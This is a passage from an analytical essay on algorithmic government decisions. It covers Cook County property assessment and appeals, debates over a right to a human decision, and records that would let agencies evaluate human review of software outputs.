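Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, is a rare case where a design change can be compared with appeals in the same system. The county assessor values each home, and the owner's tax depends on that value. The old method used simple statistical formulas with undocumented manual adjustments, and it valued cheap homes too highly compared with expensive ones. Starting in Chicago in 2021, the assessor replaced it with a machine-learning model that used more detailed location data.

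*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) reports that the new model removed about half of this unfairness in Chicago. In Liu's illustration, the owner of a $200,000 home saves about $660 a year relative to the owner of a $543,000 home. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing only three areas.

In the suburbs, the same model did not measurably reduce the over-assessment of cheaper homes. The northern suburbs already had fairly accurate values. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Assessed values stay fixed for three years at a time, so the rise in prices corrected part of the over-assessment before the new model was introduced in 2023. A reassessment by an earlier method in 2020 added little to that correction. Prices then stalled, which left the new values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest. The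 benefit of a design change therefore depends partly on when it happens, and can disappear even if the software stays the same. Liu recommends scheduling audits in response to market movements instead of at fixed intervals.

About 13% of Cook County homes had an appeal in a given year, close to the 12% in the model. A home assessed at about 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have an appeal, and the appeal was 23 points more likely to succeed. Owners in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents appealed less often. Even so, the new model's improvement in fairness was almost exactly the same after both stages of appeal as before them, probably because appeals lowered values by only about 1.2% on average.

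Appeals by businesses had a larger effect. *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Pappas, 2025), a report by the county treasurer, estimates that appeals moved nearly $2 billion in tax from businesses to homeowners in three years, and that homeowners in low-income, Black and Latino areas paid a disproportionate share. Some of those appeals were probably justified, because office values fell as more people worked from home (Axios, *Property taxes hit low-income areas hard*, 2025).

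By contrast, the Cook County Assessor's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025) cites a University of Chicago study of how much the assessment reforms saved middle- and lower-income homeowners. This sum can't be subtracted from the earlier one because the two cover different periods and compare tax bills with different alternatives.

### Whether people are owed a human decision

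A person may want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones.

Binns set out the reasoning more fully in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019). A model learns from past cases and treats everyone with the same recorded features alike. Nadia's city could add her trade, employer and pay dates to the data, but her score would still depend on how other people with those features had behaved. The extra data would only make the group she is compared with smaller. An officer, however, can ask for information that nobody planned to collect and decide that it matters.

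*Street-Level Algorithms* adds that an official can refine the criteria while working through an unfamiliar case, whereas an algorithm at best improves after it has decided the case. This is less true of language models, which could read a note from Nadia's employer even if no designer had expected one. Binns could reply that the model would still be generalising from its training text, though one could say something similar about an experienced officer.

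Human decisions may also be less individual than they seem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined hearings in Harris County, Texas, where judges decide on bail for people accused of minor crimes. The researchers trained a model on each judge's decisions and found that short, simple formulas could generally reproduce them. This weakens the case for human judgment in busy courts and offices but does not refute it, because a formula can fit most of a judge's decisions and still miss the few unusual cases where individual justice matters most.

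Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that an organisation may apply human judgment unevenly. If one officer phones claimants with late wages and another does not, people in the same position will get different decisions.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four reasons for giving people a right to a human decision by the government:

- greater accuracy across the population
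- a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons
- the need for reasoned decisions about individuals
- the wider effects of machine decisions on society

Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that also respects due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision requires a moral judgment. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

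Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had used machine learning to find defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes. He also points out that many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when people worked with MIDAS. He thinks a compulsory audit or an ombudsman would enforce the right better than individual lawsuits.

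A small example shows where Binns and Huq disagree. Suppose 100 claimants in Nadia's city score 82 and the score is perfectly calibrated, so 82 of them are hiding income and 18, including Nadia, are not. Stopping all 100 benefits produces 18 mistakes. An officer who talks to everyone might clear 12 of the 18 honest claimants but also believe 15 of the dishonest ones. That leaves 6 people wrongly stopped and 15 wrongly paid, or 21 mistakes, so by that count the officer has made the decisions worse. But if stopping an honest person's rent money is twice as bad as paying a dishonest claimant, the software's mistakes count as 36 and the officer's as 27. Binns would add that Nadia was owed the conversation regardless of the total.

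Huq is more persuasive about systemic errors, because an audit of the city's software could find the late-wages problem in everyone's case, while a conversation helps only one person. On Nadia's own claim, Binns has the stronger argument. The city is accusing her of past conduct rather than predicting what she will do, and it would be unfair to blame her for what people with similar records did.

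Solove and Matsumi (2024) also believe that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle. But they share Green's concern that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

Green proposes dividing the work between people and software according to how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should normally decide, and should use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

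People may want a human to decide partly so that they can be heard. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one. A hearing before the AI judge and clearer reasons narrowed the gap. The experiments measured how fair a procedure seems, so they don't test Binns's claim about what people are owed.

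### Substitution and dependence

People always take part in an automated decision at some stage, even if only by building the software. Huq therefore sees the dispute over human decisions as one about when people should be involved. Moving them to a different stage works only if the forms of involvement can replace each other.

Combining review, the design change and appeals helps in the model, but by less than the sum of their separate gains. Reviewers remove a net 550 mistakes when the agency leaves its software unchanged. After the design change, they would catch 1,200 of the remaining 4,000 mistakes but make 960 new ones, a net gain of only 240. With appeals as well, between about 3,400 and 3,500 mistakes would remain, depending on how many of the reviewers' new mistakes are refusals that people can appeal. Adding up the three separate gains would suggest that only 2,970 remain.

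But each form also depends on work done at other stages. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it did not test how well reviewers perform. Suppose the agency's software sends them only 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions. If those contain half of the mistakes, the reviewers catch 750 and make 175 new ones, which leaves 4,425. That is slightly better than reviewing everything, for a fifth of the work. If the 20,000 contain only a tenth of the mistakes, the reviewers catch 150 and make 195 new ones, which leaves 5,045, more than the 5,000 there would be with no review. Whether review helps at all therefore depends on how the designers choose which files to send.

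An appeal depends even more on earlier work. Stewart describes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person gets no reason for the decision.
- The person gets a reason but no evidence with which to test it.
- The person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- The appeal body has no clear standard for judging the case.
- The person wins, but nobody corrects the decision.

Lack of access to evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 disputes Stewart studied, though disputes that never reach a court or regulator may fail for other reasons. An appeal body cannot supply that evidence if the agency never recorded which data the software used.

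An impact assessment needs evidence about reviewers if it counts them as a safeguard. Green recommends quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the officials who will do the job. The agency would monitor these officials after launch, for example by checking whether they override the software more often for one racial group than another.

### Records that connect the forms

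An agency could replace many of the model's invented figures with its own if it kept the right records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about checking software written by AI, proposes several measures that would work equally well for decisions about people. One is the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch. If the agency slips 40 wrong decisions into the reviewers' files and they find 12, the share is 30%. Another is how often reviewers override the software, compared with how often it is known to be wrong. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who has approved all of 1,000 typical files has probably missed about 50 mistakes.

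| Record | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that reviewers catch | Assessors, to decide whether review is a real safeguard |
| Time spent on each file, and evidence opened | Managers, to set workloads |
| Reviewer's judgment before seeing the software's output | Assessors, to measure how far the software changes decisions |
| Reason for each override | Designers, to find missing or unclear rules |
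| Correct decisions that reviewers reversed, from a random sample | Managers, to see whether review does more good than harm |
| Filing rate by income and neighbourhood | Appeal bodies, to find people who need help |
| Cause of each successful appeal | Designers, to correct systemic errors and reopen similar cases |

The reason for an override is more useful if the record also shows what the reviewer changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed technical standard for people who work with AI agents, would record the original output, the changes, the reviewer's name and reasons, and the time. It distinguishes overrides that improve how the software carried out a sound decision from those that replace the decision. For example, if officers often rewrite a refusal letter but still refuse the claim, the agency needs a better letter, but if they often approve the claim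 instead, it may need a better rule.

Using the cause of each successful appeal to find similar mistakes could reduce the number of mistakes the most. Suppose 120 of the 480 people who win their appeals had late wages, like Nadia. In the model, 9.6% of the people wronged appeal and win, so about 1,250 people probably had the same problem. If the agency finds the other 1,130 and corrects their decisions, the number of mistakes falls from 4,520 to 3,390, compared with 4,000 after the design change. The agency can then correct the rule for the following year. The estimate assumes that people with late wages appeal and win as often as everyone else. If they appeal less often, the number affected is higher than 1,250.
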